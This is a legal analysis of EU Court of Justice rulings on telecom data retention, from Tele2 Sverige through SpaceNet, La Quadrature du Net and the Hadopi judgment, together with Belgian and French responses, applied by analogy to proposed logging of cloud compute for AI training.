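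Ojanen disagrees, arguing that five defects jointly made the Directive invalid. He counts the breadth of coverage and the missing link to a threat as separate defects. In his view the judgment was "not necessarily a total knock-out" for mandatory retention, and lawmakers could use its criticisms to draft a valid law. The wording of paragraph 69 supports him, because it bases the conclusion on "all the foregoing considerations" without singling one out.

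Some opponents of retention also accepted a narrower reading. In *Davis & Ors v SSHD*, a High Court case in London against the British government, the claimants' barrister conceded that the CJEU could not have meant to confine retention to suspects and people whose data would help with serious criminal cases, accepting that this would be wholly impracticable. She argued instead that general retention was unlawful unless accompanied by sufficiently strict rules on access. The concession did not bind any court, but it is significant because her clients stood to gain from the broader reading.

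The broader reading still seems to fit the reasoning better. If storage is an interference in its own right, it needs its own justification, and having a judge review police requests does not justify keeping records that nobody requests. Storage does less harm when the law tightly controls who can read the data, which is the best argument against the broader reading, but this does not resolve the objection in paragraph 58 that the Directive covered people with no connection to crime.

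For laws aimed at fighting crime, the CJEU later adopted the broader reading, notably in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016). But in September 2026 another Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar, proposed allowing general retention if providers keep the categories of data strictly apart, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

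## Tele2 Sverige, Garda Síochána and SpaceNet: what counts as targeted

The Court of Justice applied its 2014 reasoning to national retention laws in three judgments between 2016 and 2022. Each time it rejected storing everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. It accepted *targeted retention*, which covers only the people, places or periods that a law selects by objective criteria. Governments and campaigners still disagree about how selective those criteria must be.

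### Retention as the exception

The first case began the day after the 2014 ruling, when the Swedish phone company Tele2 told the authorities it had decided to stop retaining data, according to *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU*, a 2021 article by two European Commission officials. The telecoms regulator ordered Tele2 to continue. The Court heard the dispute together with a British challenge, a later stage of *Davis & Ors v SSHD*.

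In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016), the CJEU extended the ban on general and indiscriminate retention to national laws, largely for the reasons it had given in 2014. It also reasoned that the ePrivacy Directive makes erasure the default, so a law that makes companies store all traffic and location data on all users turns the exception in Article 15(1) into the rule (paragraphs 89 and 104).

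That argument might not help someone challenging a compute log, which the Directive probably does not cover. But the Court also repeated its 2014 objection, based on the Charter, to retaining data about people with no link to serious crime (paragraph 105).

The 2016 judgment also went further on the harm of storing data. The CJEU held that traffic and location data can be used to build a profile of a person that is "no less sensitive" than the content of their communications (paragraph 99), and that storing the data could affect how people use phones and the internet, and therefore their freedom of expression (paragraph 101).

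The judges then held, in paragraph 108, that a country may order targeted retention to fight serious crime if it limits the categories of data, the means of communication, the people affected and the retention period to what is strictly necessary. Objective criteria must connect the data to that aim and, under paragraph 110, must "actually … circumscribe, in practice" the extent of the measure and the public it affects.

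A retention law can cover people who are not suspects if their data are likely to reveal at least an indirect link with serious crime. The Court gave the example of an area where the risk of such crime is high (paragraph 111). If smugglers use a particular port, a law could cover every phone there, even though most belong to dockers and lorry drivers.

### The Irish murder case and the accepted criteria

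In March 2015 an Irish court sentenced a man to life imprisonment for murder. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention* names him as Graham Dwyer. His victim had disappeared in August 2012, and the remains were not found until September 2013. The evidence included traffic and location data from phone calls, which companies had to store for two years under a 2011 Irish law. Dwyer argued that this law breached EU law and that the trial court should not have admitted the data. In 2018 the Irish High Court agreed with him about the law. The state appealed to the Supreme Court, which referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice.

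The Irish Supreme Court considered general retention the only effective option because police often have no reason to suspect anyone before a serious crime happens, and singling out groups or areas could be discriminatory. It thought preserving data after a crime was useful only if the police could identify a suspect very early. In the murder case, investigators needed records in September 2013 that were already 13 months old, and a law aimed at known suspects might never have covered the right phones.

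The CJEU still rejected general retention in *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022). Ireland's Supreme Court had asked whether it would have to find the national law incompatible with EU law even if it concluded, on all the evidence, that general retention was essential and strictly necessary for fighting serious crime, and the CJEU in effect answered yes. By analogy, a government might still lose even if it proved that only blanket logging could catch developers who split up their training runs, at least if its aim was fighting crime.

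The judges replied that criminal investigations depend on many methods, not just one (paragraph 69), and that the Irish court had understood targeting too narrowly (paragraph 75). The authorities need not know in advance who will commit a crime or where. The judgment accepts these criteria:

- A law may select people whom the authorities have identified, on objective and non-discriminatory grounds, as a threat. Examples are people under investigation and people with a conviction for serious crime who are at high risk of reoffending (paragraphs 77 and 78).
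- It may select areas with a high rate of serious crime. The authorities can rely on average crime rates and do not need specific signs that someone is planning a crime there (paragraphs 79 and 80).
- It may select very busy or strategic places, such as airports, stations, ports and tollbooths. Companies can then keep data on everyone who uses a phone there at a given time (paragraphs 79 and 81).

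A family flying on holiday would appear in the airport's records, but the airport criterion would not cover calls they made from home the evening before. The authorities must change the selected areas when the reasons for selecting them change (paragraph 82).

On discrimination, the CJEU answered that the average rate of serious crime has nothing to do with any potentially discriminatory factor. This seems too quick, because even if the criterion is neutral, it could still select mostly poor areas, where the great majority of residents have committed no crime.

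Paragraph 83 allows countries to devise other objective and non-discriminatory criteria, provided that they do not use them to bring back general retention. This matters for compute monitoring because a person's criminal record and the local crime rate are poor predictors of who might train a dangerous model. A government would probably want to use the size of the computing job instead, a criterion no court has yet considered.

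The judges also confirmed that a country may require companies to keep basic identity data on all their customers, without targeting, even to fight ordinary crime. For example, it can make shops check and record the identity papers of anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card (paragraph 72). Requiring cloud firms to record who their customers are would therefore be easier to defend than requiring them to record what each customer does.

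### Quick preservation of existing data

The CJEU also approved *expedited retention*, or a "quick freeze", which is an order to preserve data that a company already holds and would otherwise erase. The authorities can issue the order as soon as the law lets them open an investigation into a possible serious crime (paragraph 91). The order must apply for a specified period, and a court must be able to review it.

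A freeze can cover people other than suspects, including the victim and the victim's friends and colleagues (paragraph 88). It can also cover a place, or a person who has disappeared (paragraph 90). If the Irish police had been able to order a freeze in August 2012, the phone companies could have preserved the victim's records and those of people who had been in contact with the victim. An order in September 2013 would have preserved only the records the companies still had.

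That weakness would probably matter less for compute. Cloud firms already keep detailed billing records, so an investigator who suspected an illegal training run could often freeze useful records without a general logging law. A freeze would still work only if somebody noticed the run before the firm deleted its records.

### Serious crime and national security

The CJEU has allowed general retention, for a limited time, when a country faces a serious threat to its national security. At the hearing in the Irish case, the European Commission argued that particularly serious crime should count as such a threat. The CJEU rejected this argument, reasoning that threats to national security involve activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism (paragraph 61). The threat must also be genuine and present, or at least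 foreseeable, whereas the risk of serious crime is general and permanent (paragraph 62).

Denmark argued that if companies were already storing everyone's records because of a security threat, the police should be able to use them to investigate serious crime. The judges rejected this too, because it would have made the ban on retaining everyone's data to fight crime largely ineffective (paragraph 100). The authorities may use stored data only for the aim that justified storing them, or for a more important one (paragraph 98).

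A government that wanted to log all computing would therefore have to choose its stated aim carefully. These rulings would count against it if that aim were to enforce criminal penalties for unlicensed training, however heavy the penalties.

### Why Germany's short periods did not save its law

Germany had tried to meet the 2014 objections by requiring companies to store less data for less time. They had to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten. They could not keep the content of communications, the addresses of websites or data from email services. The law also exempted telephone helplines for people in psychological or social distress.

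The security rules were strict as well. Companies had to encrypt the data and store them on isolated systems, apart from the data they used for normal operations. They also had to log each access, which required at least two specially authorised people. If the 2006 Directive had failed only because its defects added up, as Ojanen argued, a law like this might have survived.

In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), the CJEU found that the German law still required general retention. The law covered practically the whole population, without any distinction by person, time or place (paragraph 83). The German government said that 1,300 entities were on the register of exempt helplines, which the Court considered a small proportion of users. Lawyers, doctors and journalists were not exempt (paragraph 82).

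The interference was just as serious despite the shorter retention periods. Someone who made ten mobile calls a day would still have about 700 calls on file after ten weeks, along with their location at the start of the most recent 280. The CJEU held that this was enough to allow the same precise conclusions about private life as in 2014 (paragraph 90). It judged seriousness by the kind of data stored, because the interference happens before anyone looks at the data (paragraph 89).

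Article 15(1) allows retention only for a limited period, so a time limit is necessary for a targeted scheme but not sufficient. The security rules did not make the law compatible with EU law either. The judges repeated the finding from the Irish case that rules on access cannot remedy the interference caused by general storage (paragraph 91).

Cutting the retention period of the hypothetical blanket log described earlier from one year to four weeks would probably not make it targeted, because the log would still cover every customer. It is less clear whether storing such a log would be a serious interference at all. SpaceNet concerned data that could reveal people's private lives in detail, and a list of chip types and session times may reveal much less.

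Germany has since moved towards storing a narrower kind of data. Its government has adopted a proposal that would require internet access providers to store IP addresses for three months (González Vidal and Mildebrath, *Towards new EU data retention rules*, 2026). The proposal also includes a quick freeze for certain traffic and location data.

### Belgium's geographic criteria

Few countries have tried to write a targeted law. Mildebrath and González Vidal, drawing on work by Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, report that some authorities still describe their systems as targeted because they limit the retention period, although this does not count as targeting under the case law. Belgium made a more serious attempt. After its Constitutional Court had annulled two retention laws, parliament passed a third in July 2022, which selects areas partly by their crime rates.

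The calculation uses serious offences per 1,000 inhabitants in each judicial district, averaged over three years. According to Patrick Breyer's *"Targeted" Data Retention*, the draft law set thresholds of three, five and seven. Companies would keep traffic and location data on everyone in a district that reached the lowest threshold, and could have to keep it longer if the crime rate was higher. Breyer, a critic of data retention who was then a member of the European Parliament, collected crime figures from more than 1,000 police documents and found that every district exceeded the lowest threshold.

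The draft would also require companies to keep data around sensitive sites, and across the whole country if the official threat level rose to three. *New Belgian data retention law* (2021), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists airports, stations, hospitals, motorways and research centres among the sensitive sites, along with every municipality that contained critical infrastructure, such as a power plant. EDRi concluded that the plan came close to general retention.

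The academic lawyers Franssen and Van de Heyning reached a similar view of the final law. They write in *Belgium's New Data Retention Legislation* that it appears at first sight to comply with the case law but actually covers "(almost) the entire territory and thus all citizens".

*Réponse à question écrite 383 de Sophie De Wit* (2026), an official answer to a Belgian member of parliament, goes further than the critics by stating that the retention law reaches 100 per cent of the population. It lists the districts covered, drawing on crime figures extracted in April 2024. The small district of Eupen differs only in having a nine-month retention period. The answer adds that Belgium does not select categories or groups of people for retention. The authorities can order data on particular individuals to be preserved only in a specific criminal investigation.

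Belgium can reasonably reply that the CJEU approved average crime rates as a criterion in the Irish judgment, and the Belgian thresholds are objective and public. But the judgment refers to areas with a *high* rate of serious crime, and it is hard to see how every district in a country can have one. In a legal opinion reported by Patrick Breyer, the former EU judge Vilenas Vadapalas argued that even an above-average rate would not be enough.

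EDRi and its Belgian member, Liga voor Mensenrechten, disputed the reliability of the figures in a letter about the draft, writing that the police database contains numerous errors. They added that some online services cannot sort their users by area and would probably store data on the whole country.

The CJEU has not ruled on the Belgian zones. In September 2024 Belgium's Constitutional Court rejected some of the challenges to the law and referred other questions to the CJEU (Cour constitutionnelle, *La Cour rejette en partie les recours contre la nouvelle loi*, 2024). *Data Retention Rules in Belgium* (2024), by EuroISPA, which represents internet providers, reports that the court approved geographic targeting itself. The case now before the CJEU concerns the law's rules on fraud and network security, and Berthélémy and Lund regret that it will not address the zones.

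### Governments' objections and the campaigners' reply

In a 2025 survey by the Council of the EU, all 15 governments that responded considered targeted retention insufficient. Mildebrath and González Vidal summarise the governments' concerns that it could weaken investigations, cause technical difficulties and raise constitutional problems. They also report that Estonia called the Court's alternatives technically impractical and said that they did not meet investigators' needs. The campaigners themselves give some support to Estonia's technical objection, since they say in their letter about Belgium that some online services cannot target users by location.

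The governments proposed varying the retention period by category of data, with strict rules on security and access. This resembles the German law that failed in 2022. Some members of a Commission expert group suggested targeting access to the data instead of storage. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, objected that safeguards on access cannot make up for missing safeguards on storage. The CJEU held the same in the Irish and German cases.

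Quick freezes do not fully meet the governments' concerns. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and prosecutors, warn that companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. Companies also differ in which traffic data they keep for their own purposes and for how long.

EDRi replies that companies already hold ample data for their own business, that nobody has shown compulsory retention produces much better results, and that police have less intrusive methods that work equally well. It also considers existing arrangements for obtaining data from other EU countries sufficient. It wants the Commission to take legal action against countries whose laws break the Court's rules, instead of proposing a new retention law.

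Some evidence supports the campaigners. Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general retention law for criminal investigations and rely on business records or preservation orders. National figures from around 2011 suggested that about 70 per cent of the stored data police requested was at most three months old, and about 90 per cent at most six. Companies may still hold some data of that age for billing. But the figures do not show how many investigations fail because older records are missing. The Netherlands also now supports a new EU law.

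The governments' practical objections may be right, but the CJEU has already rejected them as a justification for general retention. In the Irish case, it held that the difficulty of defining a targeted scheme does not entitle a country to store everyone's data (paragraph 84). A French Senate report doubted that the judges were unaware of these problems, since about 20 countries had explained them to the Court in its most important retention cases. The Court could still change course in the pending Belgian case, where, according to the CJEU, the Advocate General has proposed a different approach based on how companies store the data.

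### The test for a targeting criterion

Under the current case law, a criterion must relate to the threat and exclude most people. The Court has not set a percentage, so "most" is an inference, but it follows fairly naturally from the principle that retention must be the exception. A law covering only phone numbers that end in seven would exclude about 90 per cent of users, but would fail because the last digit has nothing to do with crime. Belgium's crime thresholds relate to crime but don't meet the second requirement, because they exclude nobody.

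A compute threshold could fail in the same way as Belgium's if a government set it too low. A duty to log every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP would relate to the danger and leave out almost every customer. Requiring logs of anyone who rented one chip for an hour would also set a compute threshold, but it would cover nearly all customers. A threshold that started high could also stop being selective if a government kept lowering it as algorithms improved.

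## La Quadrature du Net and Privacy International (2020): the national security exception

The Court of Justice lets governments require more data retention when their aim is national security. On 6 October 2020, between the Swedish and Irish cases, its Grand Chamber (the 15-judge panel that hears important disputes) delivered two judgments. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it allowed a country facing a serious threat to its national security to make phone and internet companies store everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time. In *Privacy International*, it ruled that a country may not make these companies send all such data to its intelligence agencies.

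### The French, Belgian and British laws

France required phone companies, internet access providers and content hosts (firms that store what users publish online) to keep all users' traffic, location and identity data, and some account and payment details. The challengers included the campaign group La Quadrature du Net and the phone company Free Mobile, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). A 2015 French intelligence law also let the government have companies automatically search all users' data for signs of terrorism, and let it follow some people's data in real time.

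Belgium had a similar retention law. Its Constitutional Court told the CJEU that, besides aiding policing, the law helped the state meet its duty to protect children from sexual abuse.

The British system went further because section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let ministers direct phone networks to pass traffic and location data in bulk to the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, had found the bulk regime necessary for national security. It also thought that the transfers fell outside EU law, as the barrister Knight (2020) explains in a note on the case.

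### Whether EU law applies to national security

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Nine governments, including those of France, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom, argued that the ePrivacy Directive therefore could not apply to a retention law with a security purpose. Article 1(3) of the Directive gave this argument some support, because it excludes state activities in public security, defence and state security.

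The CJEU held that the ePrivacy Directive can apply to national security laws. Article 15(1) lists national security as a reason for restricting confidentiality, which would have no effect if every security law were already outside the Directive. Whether the Directive applies depends on who handles the data. If an intelligence agency intercepts signals with its own equipment and imposes no duty on a company, the Directive does not apply, though the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights still do. If the state orders a phone company to keep or hand over records, EU law applies whatever the purpose. By analogy, an order to cloud firms would probably still be subject to EU law even if the government called it a security measure.

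Tzanou and Karyda (2022), in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, accept this result but find part of the reasoning unconvincing. In 2006 the CJEU had held that airlines' transfers of passenger records to the US authorities fell outside the EU's data protection law of the time because their purpose was public security. Private companies handled the data in that case too. In 2020 the Court distinguished the older ruling by comparing the wording of the two directives, an argument Tzanou and Karyda call circular. They would have preferred the Court to abandon the 2006 ruling openly, which they think would have been more likely to persuade sceptical governments.

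The judgment also applied beyond telecommunications. The CJEU assessed the French rules on content hosts under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 23(1) of the GDPR lets countries restrict data protection rights for reasons such as security. The CJEU held that this article, read with the Charter, does not allow a law that requires hosting firms to generally and indiscriminately retain personal data related to their services.

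This is probably the closest that either judgment comes to cloud computing. Even if the ePrivacy Directive does not cover a compute log, the GDPR ruling suggests that a similar ban could still apply. The comparison is imperfect because a firm that rents out chips is not necessarily hosting anything for the public. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so it would apply more readily to a student's rental record than to a record of chips rented by an aircraft manufacturer.

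### When a state may retain everyone's data

The CJEU confirmed the ban on general retention for fighting crime, even serious crime (paragraph 141). It also said that storing everyone's data may deter whistleblowers and people who communicate under professional secrecy, such as a lawyer's clients, and that this effect grows with the amount of data (paragraph 118).

In paragraph 135, the Court defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's "fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures", especially those that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself. Terrorism is the only example given. The definition would clearly cover a bombing campaign against railway stations but not a gang of car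 thieves. Because it includes economic structures, it is not confined to violence, which matters for whether a danger from AI could meet it.

In paragraph 136, the CJEU ranked national security above the other aims in Article 15(1), including the fight against serious crime. It reasoned that threats to national security differ in nature and seriousness from the general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones. National security can therefore justify deeper intrusions than fighting crime can. The court relied on this distinction in 2022 when it refused to treat serious crime as a threat to national security.

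In 2014, the Court had objected that blanket retention covers people with no connection to the danger. It answered that objection in paragraph 137, reasoning that even if a measure applies to all users without any apparent connection to a threat, the existence of the threat is "in itself, capable of establishing that connection". While the country faces a serious threat, the law therefore need not require any further link between that threat and each person whose data it covers.

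The weakest step in the reasoning is the claim that a threat to national security is enough to link everyone's data to that threat. A retired teacher in Brest has no more to do with a terrorist plot during an alert than she had the month before. The CJEU seems in effect to have waived the requirement of a link because the aim was weightier, and it might have been clearer to say so. The step also fits poorly with the 2014 ruling that an aim's importance alone cannot make retention necessary.

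Much therefore depends on the conditions attached to the exception:

- There must be "sufficiently solid grounds" for considering that the country faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" (paragraph 137). A general sense that the world is dangerous would not be enough.
- Each order may last only as long as is strictly necessary. The government may renew it if the threat persists, but each order must have a foreseeable end and the retention cannot be systematic (paragraph 138).
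- A court or an independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision. The reviewer checks both that the threat exists and that the authorities are observing the conditions and safeguards (paragraph 139).

The CJEU did not set a maximum length for an order or a maximum number of renewals. It also did not explain how a reviewer should test a threat assessment that rests on secret intelligence.

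France and Belgium also argued that the Charter itself obliges a state to protect people. Article 6 gives everyone a right to "liberty and security", and the French court asked whether this could support general retention. The CJEU answered that the article protects people from arbitrary detention by the state and does not oblige the state to punish particular crimes (paragraph 125). It gave more weight to Belgium's argument about child abuse, agreeing that a state can have a duty to investigate and prosecute such abuse effectively. But even this duty could not justify such a serious interference with the rights of practically the whole population unless their data had at least an indirect link to the aim (paragraph 145). A government that defended blanket logging as a duty to protect people from dangerous AI would probably receive a similar answer, unless it could also use the national security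 exception.

### The scale of aims and intrusions

The two judgments turned the earlier case law into a sliding scale, where the more the data reveal about a person, the more important the aim must be. The table is based on the formal ruling in FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment*.

| Type of data | Aim | Permitted scope | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | National security, during a serious threat | All users | Limited, renewable period; binding review |
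| Traffic and location data | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security | People or areas chosen by objective, non-discriminatory criteria | Limited, renewable period |
| Traffic and location data that companies already hold (quick freeze) | National security, serious crime | Data that may help to solve an offence or attack | Specified period; judicial review |
| IP addresses at the source of a connection | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security | All users | Limited period |
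| Civil identity | National security, public security, any crime | All users | No time limit required |

The measures in every row also require clear and precise rules and effective protection against abuse. eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, considers the scale a possible model for national and EU legislation, but doubts whether lawmakers can implement it and whether it would be practical for the police.

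The row on civil identity is the most permissive, in line with *Ministerio Fiscal*. The IP address at the source of a connection reveals more than a name and postal address. It identifies the line someone used to go online, and an investigator could combine it with website records to trace much of what that person read. The CJEU therefore treated blanket storage of these addresses as a serious interference, but permitted it because the IP address may be the only way to find someone who commits an offence online.

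No single row covers a whole compute log. The customer's name belongs with civil identity and the address used to log in belongs with IP addresses, but no row covers the number of chips or the length of a session. A court would have to decide how much those last two fields reveal about a person before it could say how important the aim must be to justify retaining them.

### Searching everyone's data automatically

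The French intelligence law raised a further question because it made companies analyse data as well as store them. The authorities set the search criteria, and the companies' systems checked all users' traffic and location data against them. For instance, the software might look for phones that had contacted a certain combination of numbers. The system would pass on only the matches, so officials would not see most of the data.

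The CJEU held that automated analysis affects everyone whose data it checks, including people it never flags. A country may therefore require such analysis only while it faces the same kind of serious threat that justifies general retention, and a court or independent body must be able to make a binding decision on whether that threat exists. The CJEU also required specific and reliable search criteria, and a human check of each match before the authorities act against anyone.

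Authorities may collect a person's data in real time only if they have a valid reason to suspect that the person is involved in terrorism in some way, and a court or independent body approves the collection beforehand. In urgent cases, the review must take place within a short time. A serious threat to the country is not enough, because tracking a person's phone around a city reveals more about them than checking their records once against a list of criteria.

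The rule on automated analysis could matter for compute monitoring. To catch a developer who splits a training run among many accounts, a government would have to search all customers' logs for jobs that seem related. Such a search would be much like the French ones. A court might therefore object to it even if it allowed the logs to be kept, unless the country faced a serious threat to its national security or the court decided the logs revealed too little for these rules to apply.

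### Why the British transfers failed

In *Privacy International*, the intelligence agencies received everyone's records from companies without having to request a particular person's. The CJEU held that transferring data to an authority amounts to giving it access, so a law that requires wholesale transfer gives the state general access to the whole population's data. The court ruled that this went beyond what was strictly necessary, although the British tribunal had found that national security required the regime.

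The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that duties to forward or retain data on everyone are particularly serious interferences where there is no link between people's conduct and the aim of the law. This raises a difficulty because the judges accepted in the French case that a threat could supply the missing link, but did not accept this in the British case, decided the same day.

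The CJEU probably objected to the transfer itself. When companies keep the data, an official has to request particular records, and a judge or other independent body can refuse. Once an agency has a copy of everything, nobody outside it controls each search. The exception in *La Quadrature du Net* also refers only to orders to retain data, not to forward them. A less likely explanation is that the British law failed because it did not require ministers to show a specific, current threat. In that case, a government could cure the defect by adding that condition.

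On this reading, a law that left compute logs with cloud firms might qualify for the national security exception. The harsher design described earlier, which would send all the records to a government database, would resemble the British system and probably would not qualify.

### What happens to unlawful laws and evidence

The Belgian court had also asked whether it could temporarily leave an unlawful retention law in force to avoid disrupting investigations. The CJEU refused, because companies would have had to keep storing data in breach of EU law.

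The Court was more flexible about evidence. National law generally determines whether a criminal court may use data that a company stored unlawfully. A court must disregard such evidence only if the accused cannot comment on it effectively, it concerns a field the judges do not know, and it is likely to have a decisive influence on their findings of fact. For example, a court may be able to use unlawfully stored location records that place a phone near a robbery if the defence has had a proper chance to examine and challenge them. A state can therefore still secure convictions with data stored under a retention law that has been ruled unlawful.

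### The French response

The dispute then returned to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net (2021) wrote in its brief for the case that the Prime Minister's defence, submitted in January 2021, sought in substance to deprive the CJEU's ruling of effect.

In April 2021, France's Conseil d'État declined to consider whether the CJEU had exceeded its powers. It reasoned that France's Constitution protects certain aims, such as preventing terrorism and finding offenders, more strongly than EU law does. The court explained in its press release that it therefore had to check that the CJEU's limits did not endanger those aims (Conseil d'État, 2021).

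France's Conseil d'État found that the threat to national security justified general retention of traffic and location data, but faulted the rules for not requiring a regular review of that threat. It required the government to carry out such reviews under the supervision of the administrative courts. The judges also held that France could not require general retention of these data for other purposes. They upheld general retention of less revealing information, which Simon (2021) lists as civil identity, payments, contracts, accounts and IP addresses.

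The decision also affected the commission that checks requests from the French intelligence services. The commission gave the Prime Minister an opinion before each measure, but the Prime Minister could ignore it. The judges considered this insufficient because EU law requires a binding decision. An Assemblée nationale record of a 2021 defence committee hearing notes that no Prime Minister had ever overridden an unfavourable opinion. That did not help the government, since a later Prime Minister could still do so.

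On ordinary policing, the French court followed the CJEU less closely. It accepted that investigators of serious crime could use a quick freeze to obtain data that companies were storing because of the security threat. Police investigating a murder could use records that companies held only because of the threat of terrorism. Conseil d'État's *Connection data* (2021) presents this access as a way to respect EU law while keeping policing effective. A year later the CJEU rejected a similar argument from Denmark, so this part of the French solution is hard to reconcile with current case law.

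*France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term* (EDRi) accuses the French judges of total disregard for European case law and of creating a "security Frexit". This overstates the decision as a whole, since the court struck down some rules and required binding oversight. But EDRi's concern about the long term has proved justified.

### Permanent retention and the limits of review

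Berthélémy and Lund, who campaign against data retention, report that retention for national security has become permanent in practice in both France and Denmark, although the CJEU arguably intended it to be exceptional. This is plausible because a terrorist threat rarely ends on a particular date, and a government can renew its order for as long as the threat persists. If a country renews a one-year order nine times, its companies will have been storing everyone's data continuously for ten years, even if they delete each record after a year.

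When the French court referred the case, it described the threats to France as "serious and persistent", so the CJEU had some warning that orders might be renewed repeatedly. The CJEU nevertheless allowed an order to be extended if the threat persisted. It also held that companies must not store data "systematically and continuously" (paragraph 142), but did not explain how to reconcile this with repeated renewals.

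In early reactions collected by eucrim, the Hamburg data protection supervisor Johannes Caspar complained that the Court had brought an "old zombie" back to life, and the data protection expert Juraj Sajfert called the French ruling a major step backwards. Tzanou and Karyda see a "progressive re-legitimisation" of bulk surveillance. Verfassungsblog's *Prioritising Member States Over Citizens* (2024) argues that the trend has continued, with the CJEU giving governments' preferences growing room.

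Others were more hopeful. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister, wrote that the Court had "stood firm" and that governments could not use the exceptions to bring back blanket retention. La Quadrature du Net called the result a "victorious defeat" because the Court had rejected bulk retention in principle but allowed exceptions.

Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger was right about laws aimed at crime, as the Irish and German judgments of 2022 confirmed. But in France and Denmark, the national security exception has largely overridden the ban on storing everyone's data, so the ban now limits only who may use the data and why. That restriction is valuable if national courts enforce it, but it does not undo the interference caused by storage.

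Whether this happens elsewhere will depend on what the reviewing courts ask. If they ask only whether a terrorist threat still exists, the answer will almost always be yes. They could also ask whether storing everyone's data is still strictly necessary, or whether targeted retention would now be enough. The 2020 judgment supports this more demanding review, because it requires the reviewer to check the conditions as well as the threat, and one condition is that each order last no longer than strictly necessary.

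## The Hadopi judgment and the 2026 Belgian case: separating stored data

In 2020 the Court of Justice allowed countries to make internet providers store every customer's IP address, but only to protect security or fight serious crime. On 30 April 2024 it allowed such storage for minor offences too, including illegal file sharing, if providers keep the addresses technically separate from their other records. In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed extending this approach to all traffic and location data. If the judges agree, governments could again make companies store everyone's phone records to fight crime, which the Court has refused to allow since 2014.

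### France's anti-piracy system

The 2024 case concerned Hadopi, a French agency that enforced copyright online. (Another agency, ARCOM, has since taken over the system largely unchanged.) Four associations, including La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decree that let Hadopi process internet users' data. The system works as follows:

1. Organisations representing copyright holders monitor peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly with one another. They collect the IP addresses from which people share protected works and send them to Hadopi, along with the file name and an extract from the file.
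2. Hadopi asks the internet provider which customer had that address at that time. The provider replies with the customer's name and contact details.
3. Hadopi sends the customer a warning.
4. If someone uses the same connection to infringe copyright again within a year, Hadopi sends a second warning, which says that the conduct may be a criminal offence.
5. After a further infringement, a committee at Hadopi can refer the case to the public prosecutor.

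According to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), the agency sends internet providers several million automated requests a year. Robinson (2025), in *A 'necessary and limited development' of the data retention case law*, gives possible penalties ranging from a fine of up to €3,000 for gross negligence to three years in prison and a €300,000 fine for counterfeiting.

The second step works only if the provider has kept a record of who used each address and when, because providers often assign addresses temporarily. Most file sharing is not serious crime, so under the 2020 ruling the French system appeared to break EU law.

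The CJEU had accepted that countries could let copyright holders obtain the name behind an IP address to sue, but under its retention rulings the provider might no longer have the necessary record. Robinson suggests that this tension is one reason all 27 judges heard the case, since the CJEU reserves such sittings for cases of exceptional importance.

Szpunar was the Advocate General in this case too, and he changed his reasoning between his two opinions. In 2022 he considered storing the addresses a serious interference, but thought it justified where they were the only means of investigating an online offence. In 2023 he described the interference as of limited seriousness.

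### Why separation changed the answer

In 2020 the CJEU treated the storage of IP addresses as a serious interference because someone could use them to trace all of a person's online activity. In 2024 it held that storage is not a serious interference in every case, because the harm depends on whether anyone can combine the addresses with other records. If the storage arrangements genuinely rule out precise conclusions about people's private lives, the interference is not serious, and fighting crime in general is a sufficient aim.

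Suppose a provider stores customers' names, IP addresses, other traffic data and location data separately. An authority that asked who had a particular IP address at 9.14 p.m. on 3 March would receive one name. It could not get a record of everything that customer did in March, because no system would link the four sets of data. EDRi compares this to a "black box" that gives out only the identity behind a specific address at a specific time.

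Robinson calls the reasoning a kind of legal fiction. An IP address is still traffic data, but when an authority uses it only to identify someone, the CJEU treats it as civil identity data, the category that countries may store most freely.

The CJEU also found this storage strictly necessary, because an IP address may be the only way to identify someone who infringes copyright online, and without it there would be a "real risk of systemic impunity". EDRi had suggested that investigators could study other traces a suspect leaves on the internet, but the judges thought this might intrude more on the suspect's privacy. EDRi replies that such methods take more work, so Hadopi would use them only against the people who share the most files. This is a good point, because the judges compared the intrusion on each suspect, not the total across Hadopi's millions of requests. However, these methods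 could not identify a heavy file sharer who leaves no other traces.

The reasoning extends beyond copyright, because the CJEU also referred to other offences committed online and to offences that the internet makes easier to prepare or commit. Robinson finds this wording strikingly open-ended, and it is hard to think of many modern frauds or thefts that it would clearly exclude. By analogy, it could cover renting chips online for an illegal training run.

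### Conditions for storage and access

The formal ruling in the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) permits the French system only under detailed conditions. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* adds several from the reasoning. National law must regulate how providers store the data:

- Providers must keep names, IP addresses, other traffic data and location data completely apart.
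- The separation must be "genuinely watertight" and rely on a secure and reliable computer system.
- Providers may link an IP address to a name only through a technical process that leaves the separation intact.
- A public authority other than the one seeking the data must regularly check that the separation works.
- Providers may keep the data no longer than strictly necessary.

Further conditions apply to the authority that receives the data:

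- It may use the data only to identify a person suspected of an offence.
- Its officials may not disclose which files the person consulted, except to refer the case to a prosecutor, and may not track what the person does online.
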